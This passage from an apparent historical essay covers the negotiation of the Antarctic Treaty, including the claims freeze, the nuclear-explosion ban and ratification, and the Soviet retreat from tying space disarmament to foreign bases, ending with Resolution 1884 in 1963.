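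The intelligence agencies largely supported him. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica*, completed on 11 February 1958, listed five Soviet bases, with a sixth to follow that year. The agencies expected the Soviets to stay after the IGY but thought they were unlikely to claim territory. Without a claim, the Soviets could work anywhere and avoid a dispute with Australia, and they had no history of exploration in the unclaimed sector.

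Their forecast depended heavily on whether the United States made a claim before calling a conference. If it did, the Soviets would probably stay away, since attending might look like accepting the claim. They would be more likely to take the issue to the United Nations, with support from India and other neutral countries. If Washington called a conference without making a claim, the Soviets would probably attend. The Council's 1957 policy had combined a claim with an international arrangement, and the estimate implied that the claim could prevent the arrangement.

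American officials also disagreed over what a ban on military activity should cover. At the January meeting the generals had favoured forbidding only "purely military" uses, partly because civilian airfields are easy to convert. In a dissent to the February estimate, the State Department's intelligence director argued that if Washington insisted on an exception, for example for defensive weapons, Moscow would suspect that the West meant to bring forces in. Moscow would then probably refuse to join, and might begin to militarize its own stations.

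The decision came on 6 March 1958. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958), the Joint Chiefs still wanted to claim territory as soon as possible and to keep the Soviet Union out of any administration of Antarctica. Dulles told the Council that he had at first wanted both too, but had changed his mind. A wide American claim, he said, would immediately bring conflicting claims from others. Most of the other countries would not support excluding the Soviet Union, and he saw no way to push it out without force. He had concluded that a demilitarized Antarctica would satisfy legitimate American aims.

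Burke argued that the Russians were poor negotiating partners and would turn the proposal into propaganda. He also dismissed their historical case, because Bellingshausen had sailed around the continent without landing. Eisenhower asked why Burke had not mentioned the danger of a Soviet base that the United States could remove only by force. Burke answered that he doubted that bases there were practical. This weakened his own side's argument, since a continent with no military use was hardly worth a confrontation with Moscow.

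Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, thought everyone would like to exclude the Soviets but agreed that this was impossible. He accepted the plan, though he doubted that Moscow would accept the American terms. He pointed out that if Moscow refused, the Chiefs would have little reason to fear that it would gain a voice in running Antarctica. He wanted no agreement that the United States could not enforce, and he expected enforcement to be expensive. Dulles replied that any such expense was perhaps twenty-five years away. He compared Antarctica to Alaska, which few people had thought valuable when the United States bought it.

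The Council adopted the policy with an amendment that allowed it to exclude part of the continent if necessary. Dulles expected the most trouble on the peninsula, where the Argentine and Chilean dispute with Britain might make a joint administration impossible. Eisenhower approved the paper and foresaw "a very tough inspection problem" once there was an agreement.

### The invitation and the Soviet reply

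The United States planned to reach agreement with the friendly claimant states before approaching Moscow, but in practice the approach to Moscow followed quickly. *Cold Calculations* reports that on 24 March the State Department sent all eleven prospective participants, including the Soviet Union, a message proposing a conference. The formal invitation followed on 2 May.

The next day, in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower (1958) publicly proposed that the continent be open to all nations for scientific and other peaceful activities. The twelve countries would work out joint administrative arrangements to secure this. He presented the plan as a way to continue the cooperation of the International Geophysical Year (IGY) after December. *Time* magazine also saw a warning in the invitation, because Eisenhower had written that Antarctica might otherwise become a source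 of "political rivalries".

The United States made no claim, but it did not give up the right to make one. Daniels had told the Chiefs in January that Washington would reaffirm all its rights in the same document that invited others to negotiate. Reynolds considers the note of 2 May the strongest assertion of American rights in many years. The intelligence agencies had already considered a treaty that would bar new claims without affecting old ones. This met the objection that had defeated the plans of 1948, because no government would have to give up or share its territory.

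All eleven governments accepted. The Soviet Union also tried to get more countries invited. Dutt (1958) reported in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to Prime Minister Nehru* that by mid-June the Soviet Union had replied to Washington and informally asked India what it would think of a Soviet proposal to invite it. Dutt advised against showing any eagerness to attend.

Quarles had misjudged Moscow. The intelligence agencies had correctly expected it to come if the United States made no claim, and to insist on access to the whole continent and equal status with the claimant states. The United States issued its invitation without making a claim, and the terms allowed for both demands. The invitation also gave Moscow the part in settling Antarctica's future that it had demanded in 1950.

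### What each superpower would have lost without a treaty

If the strategic explanation is right, both governments should have had something to lose by refusing a treaty, and the United States did. Without one, the Soviet stations would have stayed and the United States would have had no agreed way to check them. It would also have had to choose between making its own territorial claim, which would offend its allies, and holding back, which might let others claim more. Beck argues in *Fifty years on* that governments cared about Antarctica mainly because they wanted to deny it to a rival and feared what might happen there in the long term. Dulles's comparison with Alaska supports this. He admitted that nobody expected military use soon, but he wanted to rule it out before anyone had a reason to try it.

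Much of the same evidence also supports the sceptics. The CIA estimate found no sign of Soviet military interest beyond the possible value of scientific data, and considered missile tests or submarine bases unlikely. Burke, the most determined opponent of including Moscow, doubted that bases would work. The United States therefore gave up very little by agreeing to ban them. Giving up a territorial claim was a bigger concession, even though the administration did so partly because it expected a claim to achieve little. The Council had decided only nine months earlier to make one, and the Chiefs still wanted it.

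Disputes among American allies also mattered, not just the rivalry between the superpowers. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, later attributed the treaty largely to a "fear of chaos" over claims. He thought the parties gained little from the treaty but had a good deal to lose without it. Much of the chaos he meant was among countries friendly to the United States, and the United States would have had to take sides.

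Moscow had less to lose from refusing a treaty. The CIA estimate predicted that it would ignore any arrangement made without it, keep its bases and continue exploring, and no government was likely to remove it by force. It had no territorial claim to protect, and its main interest in Antarctica was scientific, especially weather data that could help with farming and Arctic shipping, which it could keep collecting without a treaty. By refusing, it would mainly have lost recognised status equal to that of the claimant states and the chance to look reasonable while it negotiated with the West on larger matters.

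The strategic explanation explains this only if prestige counts as an interest. It would be stronger if Soviet leaders also feared Western bases in Antarctica. Beck notes that Soviet commentators had complained of an imperialist threat there by 1956, but the clearest evidence about Moscow's motives in 1958 comes from outside estimates by American intelligence.

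## How twelve states settled claims, bases and nuclear tests in Antarctica

The twelve governments prepared for sixteen months before holding a conference. From June 1958, their representatives met about sixty times in Washington as a secret, informal working group. Beck (1985), in *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*, traced the origins of the draft treaty to these sessions, using the papers of Admiral Dufek, formerly the Defense Department's Antarctic projects officer. The United States submitted draft articles at the twenty-sixth meeting, on 11 November 1958.

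Progress with Moscow came mainly in the spring of 1959. On 11 May the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Paul Daniels to lunch and went through the draft with him. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (Daniels, 1959) records that Menshikov did not object to letting soldiers work in Antarctica for peaceful purposes, which the United States and several other countries needed to continue their research. Daniels thought the two governments had misunderstood each other's aims on territorial rights but did not disagree in substance. Menshikov wanted to resolve all Soviet-American differences before the conference. Daniels agreed, and chose not to mention that he had ten other governments to consult. On 13 May the working group agreed to hold the conference in October. Daniels also met Menshikov's staff on 12 and 14 May, and concluded that the superpowers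 still disagreed only on which other countries could join the treaty and how the parties would settle disputes.

The informal setting probably helped the claimant states most, since their diplomats could discuss wording on territory without defending it at home. The group also put off subjects that might have ended the talks. Richard Casey, who led the Australian delegation, later reported that some representatives had feared a deadlock if anyone raised nuclear activities, so the group hardly discussed them. This got the governments to the conference, but they arrived with no agreed text on nuclear activities, which took longer to settle than any other subject.

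Before the conference, officials played down their progress. According to The Press' *Conference on Antarctica* (1959), shortly before the opening informants said that there was no draft treaty, only ten principles, and that the conference would last two or three weeks. But on its second day, the conference ordered the working group's draft articles to be circulated as an official document. The conference ended more than six weeks later.

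*Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* listed the American delegation's essential terms, which included peaceful use, an effective right of inspection, a freeze on claims and freedom of research. The United States would not sign unless the Soviet Union and all seven claimant states also signed, so a claimant such as Norway or Chile had as much power to stop the treaty as the Soviet Union did.

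### What Article IV says about claims

France reopened the article on claims on 16 October. Its delegates showed the Americans and Australians a version without paragraph 1(c), which said that signing the treaty did not mean recognising anyone's claim. Without that paragraph, a claimant could have argued later that the other parties had accepted its claim by signing. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation and chaired the conference, reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* (1959) that the Americans told the French they considered such a provision essential. The final treaty includes it.

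Each part of Article IV protects a different position:

- Paragraph 1(a) provides that no party renounces a territorial claim it has already made. This protects the seven claimant states.
- Paragraph 1(b) provides that no party gives up or weakens any "basis of claim" it may have, such as past exploration. This protects the United States and the Soviet Union, which had made no claims but said they had grounds for them.
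- Paragraph 1(c) leaves every party free to recognise or reject other states' claims, as it did before.
- The first sentence of paragraph 2 provides that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can help to establish, support or deny a claim, or create any right of sovereignty.
- The second sentence of paragraph 2 bars new claims and the enlargement of existing ones while the treaty is in force.

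The first paragraph preserves the legal dispute as it stood, and the second stops any state from improving its position in it. The freeze took effect only when the treaty entered into force, on 23 June 1961. The delegates considered an interim agreement until then, but Chile objected that this would amount to a provisional treaty its parliament had not ratified, and proposed consultation through diplomatic channels instead.

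### How the article works on the Antarctic Peninsula

The Antarctic Peninsula is the only part of the continent where formal claims overlap. Britain claims the sector between 20 and 80 degrees west, Argentina the sector between 25 and 74, and Chile the sector between 53 and 90. All three therefore claim the land between 53 and 74 degrees west, which includes most of the peninsula.

Suppose that Argentina opens a research station in Antarctica in 1965, at 60 degrees west. It may still tell its citizens and other governments that the land is Argentine, and Britain and Chile may still assert their own claims. But Argentina cannot cite the station as legal evidence of ownership, however long people live there. Before the treaty, Britain might have felt obliged to protest or to build a station nearby, in case a court took its silence as consent. Under Article IV, Britain can ignore the station,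 because neither the station nor a failure to respond to it affects the claims. Closing the station later would not weaken Argentina's claim either.

If Argentina, Britain and Chile ever took their dispute to court, their evidence of ownership would have to predate June 1961. Argentina could rely on a hut it built in 1950 but not on its 1965 station. It also could not extend its sector to 80 degrees west to match Britain's, because that would enlarge its claim.

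Argentina could use soldiers to run the station, but only for peaceful purposes, and could not make it a military base. Article IV does not settle which country's police would deal with a theft there. The treaty puts visiting inspectors and exchanged scientists under the law of their own country and leaves other questions of jurisdiction to later meetings.

Britain, Chile and Argentina could all sign because none had to admit that it was wrong. Britain could keep its claim without paying for expeditions to defend it. Chile had advocated a standstill since 1948, but Argentina was less comfortable with one. Its president, Arturo Frondizi, told an American diplomat that atomic power might one day make Antarctica habitable and attractive to the Soviet Union, which already had stations on land that Australia claimed. According to *Cold Calculations*, both Argentina and Chile worried that freezing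 their claims had been a mistake, and the ban on nuclear explosions helped reassure them.

The claimants gave up the ability to strengthen their claims by occupying the land. The United States gave up the chance to make the claim its Joint Chiefs had wanted while the treaty lasted. But a state that expected its rivals to build as much as it did lost little by agreeing that nobody's buildings would support a claim.

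### The fight over nuclear explosions

All twelve delegations agreed from the start that Article I, which reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, ruled out nuclear weapons tests. They disagreed about explosions for civilian purposes and about radioactive waste. In 1956 India had suggested banning nuclear tests and explosions in Antarctica, but it was not invited to the conference. The subject came up there only when the Argentine delegate, Adolfo Scilingo, surprised the others on 19 October by proposing to prohibit all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose, because of the danger of fallout.

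The United States wanted to keep the right to carry out "peaceful nuclear explosions", which used a bomb for engineering or research. The US Atomic Energy Commission had started Project Plowshare in 1957 to study them. Enthusiasts hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours, and some scientists expected to develop "clean" explosives that would release no dangerous radioactive particles. Phleger argued that a treaty meant to guarantee scientific freedom should not restrict a promising kind of science. He wanted to leave the matter to the nuclear powers' test ban talks in Geneva. Britain, France and, at first, the Soviet Union supported him, and Argentina withdrew its proposal the next day.

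The other southern countries kept pressing the issue. Australia's delegates pointed out that winds from Antarctica would carry fallout over millions of Australians, even though their government was letting Britain test nuclear weapons on Australian soil. New Zealand wanted rules on waste. When the Americans suggested passing the question to other international bodies, Casey objected that the conference would be giving away "a matter of vital concern without considering its substance".

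On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise that would allow civilian explosions and waste disposal after notifying and consulting the other parties. The United States accepted this because consultation gave nobody a veto. The Soviet Union rejected it, pointing out that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, so permitting one would undermine the ban on the other. In early November Phleger reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* that the Soviets would accept either a complete ban or no article at all. New Zealand ranked four options, with a complete ban first and the compromise third. Argentina also preferred a ban, and had offered the compromise only because it expected a ban to fail. The Soviet delegate Grigory Tunkin could not understand why countries that feared explosions were proposing to authorise them.

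The compromise then failed because of Argentine politics. Frondizi had told the Americans he was satisfied with it, but his foreign ministry was not. Its officials said the public was still alarmed by the Argus explosions, which the United States had carried out over the South Atlantic the year before. The American chargé d'affaires suspected the ministry had helped create that alarm. Local elections were due in March, and deputies from Frondizi's party had questioned the ministry about the treaty. On 10 November the Argentine Congress resolved that there should be no nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and the next day the delegation asked for a permanent ban.

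The Soviet position changed twice in the following week. On 11 November the Soviet delegates said they could allow explosions if every party with a vote consented. Phleger was angry, because American policy since 1946 had been to refuse any disarmament agreement that gave the Soviet Union a veto. But an adviser on his delegation warned that the United States might appear to be "fighting to have nuclear explosions in the Antarctic", and the State Department allowed Phleger to accept. On 17 November the Soviets instead proposed a complete ban, which any later international agreement on nuclear energy would replace if all the parties had joined it. They had earlier rejected a similar Australian idea, and the other delegates met the proposal with a long silence. A newspaper report of 21 November in the New Zealand archive Papers Past still described a deal that required unanimous consent.

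Phleger accepted a ban on these terms on 24 November, "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty". The Soviets still hesitated to let later agreements override the ban, while Australia, Britain, Japan and South Africa tried to restore an exception for explosions that had unanimous consent. The Australians reported that Tunkin, the Soviet delegate, conceded on later agreements after he found himself outnumbered eleven to one. The delegates dropped the exception, and on 28 November they agreed on Article V, three days before the signing.

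The article bans all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, but not nuclear power. The United States ran a reactor at its McMurdo base from 1962 to 1972. The reactor had 438 recorded malfunctions, and the United States later removed it along with thousands of tons of contaminated soil.

The Americans defended the option of civilian nuclear explosions in Antarctica before checking whether any of their agencies wanted it. Late in the conference, State Department officials realised that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown a special interest in explosions there, and that the treaty's ban on military activity would rule out any by the Defense Department. They also decided that a ban on an uninhabited continent would not affect nuclear weapons in Europe or elsewhere. Project Plowshare never drew up plans for Antarctica. These facts support the sceptics' view that the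 superpowers banned what they did not need. They do not show that the concession was empty from the start, because the State Department thought the option worth defending for five weeks.

The dispute is harder to explain as a bargain between the superpowers. Argentina started it, and the Soviet position had force because of fear of losing the southern countries. Moscow's motives are less certain. The British guessed that Moscow feared the Americans would disguise a weapons test as a peaceful explosion. Phleger suspected that it wanted either no article or one that would help it in Geneva.

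Better relations between Washington and Moscow also helped. Nikita Khrushchev had visited Eisenhower in September, and British diplomats found the Soviet delegates unusually friendly for most of the conference. Beck considers it fortunate that the parties signed about five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations soured again.

### Who could join and who would vote

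The Soviet Union wanted to let other interested countries join. The State Department wanted to exclude countries with a "merely political interest" in Antarctica, and any that belonged to neither the United Nations nor its specialised agencies. The second condition was aimed largely at the People's Republic of China, which the United States did not recognise. Daniels thought China should never be allowed to join, though he hoped it would follow the treaty's example. The United States had also kept the negotiations outside the United Nations so that communist and non-aligned countries would have no say in them.

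The treaty separates joining from voting. Any member of the United Nations may join, but other states need an invitation supported by every state with a vote (a "consultative party"). A state that joins later has a vote only while it shows its interest through substantial research, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. The original twelve keep their votes whether or not they do research. The Soviet Union got a treaty that most countries could join, while the twelve kept control of decisions. Countries outside the group later attacked this arrangement as exclusive.

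Decisions need the approval of every consultative party, so no majority can impose a rule on a claimant state or a superpower. The United States wanted the International Court of Justice to have compulsory jurisdiction over disputes but did not make this a condition of signing. Under the final text, a dispute goes to the Court only if all the states involved agree.

The delegates also argued about the treaty's area and duration. In November, Argentina tried to extend the nuclear ban to the high seas south of 60 degrees, but withdrew the proposal under American pressure. The treaty covers the area south of that line without affecting states' rights on the high seas. It has no expiry date, although any consultative party could ask for a review conference after thirty years. Beck notes that even Daniels later wrote, wrongly, that the treaty would last for thirty years.

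The treaty provides for regular meetings but creates no secretariat. The parties were to meet in Canberra within two months of its entry into force, and then at suitable intervals, to recommend measures to their governments. Eisenhower's 1958 proposal for joint administrative arrangements had suggested something more substantial. A permanent office would probably have reminded the claimants of the plans for shared government that most of them had disliked in 1948. Governments prepared the meetings instead, holding interim meetings in Washington before the first two consultative meetings and nine sessions in Brussels before the third, according to Myhre's *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings*.

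### The American debate over ratification

The U-2 affair had already wrecked a summit in Paris when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its public hearing on the treaty on 14 June 1960. A New Zealand editorial, Papers Past's *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), expressed fear that the treaty would be thrown out along with the hopes for the summit. According to a news report of the hearing, also titled *Antarctic Treaty* in Papers Past, several witnesses called the treaty a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union. Some members of Congress wanted to postpone the treaty and claim territory instead.

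Senator Clair Engle, a California Democrat, led the opposition. He objected to giving the Soviet Union equal status in Antarctica and to the nuclear ban. He thought the United States might one day want to test weapons there, dispose of its reactor waste, or use explosions to open harbours or melt the ice cap. Phleger, who had resisted the ban for most of the conference, now defended it by citing the danger of fallout to southern countries. According to an unsigned page in his papers, apparently prepared as an answer to Engle, the United States had also always said it would accept disarmament with proper inspection, so if it rejected a treaty that provided inspection, Moscow could question its good faith.

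Phleger also told the senators that the treaty set a precedent for disarmament, for banning nuclear explosions and for the law of space. The Defense Department, however, had told the State Department that it could accept the treaty only if it set no precedent for the peaceful uses of outer space. The military had good reason to be cautious, since a rule against all military activity would have outlawed spy satellites if governments had applied it to orbit.

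The committee approved the treaty unanimously on 21 June. On 10 August the Senate voted 56 to 29 against Engle's motion to postpone it until January 1961, according to Voteview's *86th Congress > Senate > Vote 389*. The United States ratified the treaty eight days later.

The disagreement about space continued after ratification. In May 1962, American negotiators at the disarmament conference in Geneva cited the Antarctic nuclear rules as a possible precedent for space.

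## Why the Soviet Union tied space disarmament to foreign bases, then stopped

In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica and asked for no concessions elsewhere in return. But from March 1958 it would accept limits on military activity in space only if the United States also closed its bases in other countries. Soviet diplomats were still making this demand in October 1962 but dropped it eleven months later.

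The West made the first proposals. Early in 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite, the United States suggested international checks on the testing of space objects. In August the Western powers included an inspection system for space in a plan for partial disarmament. According to the State Department's summary of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union did not accept these proposals. It was testing its first intercontinental missile and was about to launch Sputnik, so inspectors would have arrived just as it was taking the lead.

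In its counterproposal of 15 March 1958, the Soviet government asked the United Nations General Assembly to discuss three matters as one item: a ban on the military use of "cosmic space", the removal of foreign military bases, and international cooperation in space research.

### What a ban on space alone would have cost Moscow

In 1958 American bombers could reach Soviet cities from airfields in Europe and North Africa, and the United States was arranging to put medium-range missiles in allied countries. The Soviet Union had no bases close to the United States and relied instead on intercontinental missiles, which could hit American cities from Soviet soil. Soviet engineers had flown one before the Americans had one that worked.

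An intercontinental missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere. If both sides had kept a ban on sending military rockets into space, the Soviet Union would have lost its best means of striking the United States. The ban would also have covered American missiles, since even medium-range missiles rise into space, but American bombers would have stayed at their airfields near the Soviet border. Moscow added foreign bases to the proposal to get something of similar value in exchange for its lead in rockets.

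Western governments refused because they thought the exchange would upset the military balance and weaken their security. If American forces had gone home across the Atlantic, the Soviet army would still have been next to Western Europe. The demand was also useful propaganda, since Moscow could call for disarmament on terms it knew Washington would reject.

### The Soviet drafts of November 1958

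A General Assembly committee debated the Soviet item that November, together with an American proposal for cooperation in space. Its report, the United Nations' *Question of the Peaceful Use of Outer Space* (1958), summarises each draft resolution. The Soviet draft of 7 November called for an international agreement with four elements:

- States would stop using space for military purposes and would launch rockets into space only under an agreed international programme.
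- Foreign military bases would be eliminated, "primarily in Europe, the Near and Middle East and North Africa".
- The United Nations would provide the framework for international control over both obligations.
- A new United Nations agency would draw up the launch programme and supervise it. It would also continue the space research of the International Geophysical Year (IGY), act as a world centre for data and coordinate national research.

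Washington had reasons to reject this even without the demand about bases. Under the first and fourth elements, an international agency would have had a say over every launch, including launches of the reconnaissance satellites the United States was developing.

On 13 November the United States and nineteen other countries made a much smaller proposal, for a temporary committee to study the peaceful uses of space and report back within a year. Five days later the Soviet delegation submitted a revised draft that dropped both the demand about foreign bases and the ban on military uses of space. It proposed only an international committee for research, with three tasks taken from the earlier list: continuing the IGY's work, exchanging information and coordinating national programmes.

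Moscow had therefore kept its offer to disarm space conditional on a concession over foreign bases. It dropped the offer and the demand together, which left its missiles as unrestricted as before. The quick retreat does not show whether the demand was sincere. The demand may have been only propaganda, but a government that took the linkage seriously would also have had no reason to keep the ban once it had given up on the bases.

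The two sides easily agreed on what was left. On 21 November the Western sponsors copied the three research tasks almost word for word into their own text. The two sides still disagreed about which countries would sit on the committee, and the Soviet delegate did not put his draft to a vote. The Western text passed on 24 November by 54 votes to 9, with 18 abstentions. The success of the IGY had given both superpowers a research programme they were willing to continue, but it had not helped them agree on weapons.

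### The demand returns, 1960–62

The question of weapons in space moved to the disarmament talks, where both sides tied it to larger issues. Between 1960 and 1962 the Soviet Union presented plans for "general and complete disarmament", under which all countries would give up nearly all their forces in stages. These plans reserved space for peaceful uses, but Moscow would not accept that part on its own or while American missile bases remained abroad. Korovin, the Soviet lawyer, had made the legal case for this position in 1959.

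Western plans for general disarmament also included a ban on putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and President Kennedy presented his September 1961 proposal to keep nuclear weapons out of space as part of such a programme. According to Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, an American official called the aim of general disarmament "pie-in-the-sky". While each government offered a space ban only as part of a plan that neither expected to carry out, the Soviet Union lost little by insisting on its demand about bases.

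Canada upset this arrangement in the spring of 1962. At the Geneva disarmament talks, its foreign minister proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space without consulting Washington. Kennedy had to decide whether the United States wanted one. On 26 May, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), he told the departments concerned that the negotiations raised the problem of what counted as a legitimate use of space, "in particular the question of satellite reconnaissance". A committee of officials then advised him to oppose a separate ban because it did not provide for inspection.

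Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case. He thought it might be better than nothing if each side declared its intentions and watched the other with its own equipment. On 5 September the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to a ban, and the CIA worried that Moscow would try to add a ban on spy satellites, but on 2 October Kennedy approved seeking a declaration.

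On 17 October, Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested a ban on bombs in orbit to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They replied that any such ban would have to come with the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia. Soviet crews were then secretly installing medium-range missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy had learned of it the day before.

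The military argument of 1958 no longer fitted the American proposal, which covered only weapons stationed in space and would have let the Soviet Union keep its intercontinental missiles. The Soviet lead was also disappearing. Khrushchev had told his nuclear scientists in July 1961 that the country lagged behind the United States in nuclear testing. Moscow may have repeated the demand because it was still the official position, or because it expected to bargain from greater strength once the missiles in Cuba were ready.

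### How the test ban separated a small agreement from a large one

Talks on ending nuclear tests, which began in 1958, had run into a similar difficulty. For most of the next five years, the two sides could not agree on inspection. The former American diplomat James Goodby attributes this to underground tests, which the instruments of the time could not reliably tell from earthquakes. Most experts thought sensors could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space well enough. In April 1963 the United States and Britain still wanted seven on-site inspections a year and seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. Moscow would accept only three stations.

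The three governments broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The United States and Britain had proposed this in 1962, but the Soviet Union had refused. Khrushchev endorsed the idea on 2 July 1963. Negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

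Nuclear explosions in space had given both superpowers a practical reason to sign. The American Starfish Prime test of July 1962 damaged at least six satellites by Buono's count, including a Soviet one and Britain's first. Soviet officials and cosmonauts condemned the test, although the Soviet Union had already exploded two nuclear weapons in space and exploded two more that October. Kennedy worried about the danger to American astronauts. He told his advisers there was little use in warning the Russians about radiation in orbit and "then going ahead and doing it ourselves".

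The treaty made an agreement on orbital weapons easier. The superpowers had already agreed not to explode nuclear weapons in space, so agreeing not to station them there was a small further step. They also had a method they could use again, which was to settle the part of a problem that each could check with its own sensors and leave the rest for later. And Moscow had accepted a limit on nuclear weapons without getting any concession on foreign bases.

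U.S. State Department staff judged in *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions* that the time had come to approach Moscow on space law, and mentioned developments in the test ban talks. According to the National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified documents, the test ban treaty raised the possibility of a new era in Soviet relations with Washington and deepened the Soviet split with China. Any separate deal with Washington before 1963 risked a quarrel with Beijing, but after August 1963 that quarrel had already happened, so a second agreement probably did little further damage to Soviet relations with China.

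### Garthoff's assurance and Gromyko's offer

Moscow still feared that the Americans would demand to inspect its rockets. In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, that his government had been "very wary" of this. Garthoff was executive secretary of the committee that had reviewed the space ban for Kennedy, so he knew the president was willing to do without inspection. He told Usachev the United States would not insist on it. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) credits Garthoff with acting on his own initiative and presents Gromyko's offer as a quick response. The Space Review reports that the Soviet Union agreed only on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch.

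On 19 September Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government was ready "here and now" to ban nuclear weapons from space. He did not mention American bases as a condition. Kennedy spoke there the next day and urged governments to build on the test ban.

The two sides then reversed positions, with Moscow wanting the more formal agreement. Gromyko proposed a joint declaration, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk told him that the Soviet draft looked too much like a treaty. Rusk explained his caution to senior officials on 8 October, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*. The superpowers had not settled Berlin, Laos or Vietnam, and he feared that a rapid series of small agreements would create "the illusion of progress". Kennedy wanted to avoid anything that Congress might regard as an international agreement made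 without its consent. He preferred a non-binding General Assembly resolution that other countries could introduce.

The officials also argued about wording. The Joint Chiefs preferred "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because they wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, perhaps to shoot down missiles. Rusk thought everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons. If the United States could not confirm this when asked, he said, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all". The general representing the Chiefs agreed.

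The CIA's representative then asked whether the Soviets would keep other uses of space out of the debate. Rusk believed they would. He said they "appeared to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance activities" and seemed to be carrying them out themselves. The representative replied that this had been the CIA's only problem.

Washington and Moscow agreed on a text, and the Mexican ambassador introduced it. The General Assembly adopted it by acclamation as Resolution 1884 on 17 October 1963, according to the U.S. State Department. The Assembly welcomed the American and Soviet statements and called on all states not to put nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies, station them in space in any other way, or help others do so. The resolution does not provide for inspection or withdrawal, and it does not cover missiles, spy satellites or foreign bases.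 Rusk had described a resolution of this kind as the bottom of a "ladder" of obligations that the two governments might later climb.

### Which change mattered most

In October 1962, the Soviet Union refused a ban that Fisher had offered Gromyko. Gromyko himself proposed much the same ban in September 1963, so whatever changed Soviet policy probably happened in the eleven months between.

The Cuban missile crisis came at the start of that period. Buono thinks the narrow escape from nuclear war made arms control in general more urgent, and he links the crisis to the test ban, the ban on bombs in orbit and the new hotline between the two capitals. Most of his evidence is American, such as a State Department planning paper on negotiations after Cuba that revived the idea of a space ban. The crisis also made the Pentagon more eager to guard against Soviet space weapons, and in August 1963 Kennedy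 gave top priority to a programme for shooting down satellites.

The Cuban missile crisis may also have weakened the Soviet demand about bases more directly. To end the crisis, Kennedy privately promised to withdraw the American medium-range missiles in Turkey, and they were gone by the end of April 1963. But the United States kept most of its foreign bases, so Moscow dropped the demand after getting only part of what it had asked for.

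Reconnaissance satellites explain why Moscow accepted a ban on weapons alone better than they explain why it stopped tying space disarmament to foreign bases. Since 1955 the Soviet government had treated photography from above as a violation of its sovereignty. Buono attributes its change of mind by the summer of 1963 to the growing usefulness of its own spy satellites, and to a slow realisation that secrecy led the Americans to overestimate Soviet strength. Now that it had spy satellites, the Soviet Union had good reason to avoid the ban on all military uses of space that it had proposed in 1958. A ban on weapons alone suited it better, and also met the CIA's objection. But Moscow could have sought that narrower ban and still tied it to foreign bases.

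Garthoff's assurance probably affected when Gromyko made his offer more than whether he made it. The declaration Kennedy approved in 1962 did not depend on inspection either, and the Soviet reply to Fisher had been about bases. But Usachev's remark suggests that Fisher had not made this clear or that Moscow had not believed him. Without Garthoff, Gromyko might have waited for a formal American proposal, and the General Assembly session might have ended without a resolution.

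The test ban is the strongest explanation for the Soviet change. The State Department's summary dates the change to after the treaty was signed, and the treaty had shown both governments that they could settle a limited question while larger ones stayed open. But the test ban was partly a result of the same change. In July, Khrushchev had accepted a partial treaty that he had rejected the year before, and whatever persuaded him may also have led him to drop the demand about bases. The most likely cause is the missile crisis, although it came more than eight months before his speech.

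Moscow continued to link some measures to others. At the October meeting, Rusk thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept another American idea, observation posts to warn of surprise attack, unless it got other measures as well. Moscow dropped its condition about foreign bases for an agreement that left its missiles alone and required no inspectors on its territory. This is consistent with the sceptics' view, since they would expect a government to stop asking for compensation once it had little to give up. But that does not explain why Gromyko still tied a ban to foreign bases in October 1962, when the ban on offer would have required him to give up just as little.

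The Soviet evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Buono supports his account of the 1961 decision to resume nuclear testing with what Khrushchev told his scientists in private and the recollections of the physicist Andrei Sakharov and Khrushchev's son. He quotes nothing comparable for the decision to drop the demand about foreign bases. His account of 1963 depends on Gromyko's public speech and on what American officials believed about Soviet motives, and Porteous relies on American records for the conversation with Usachev. The instructions Gromyko took to New York that September, or a record of the Soviet leaders discussing them, would show whether they had decided on the offer before Garthoff spoke to Usachev.

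## The United Nations space committee and its consensus rule

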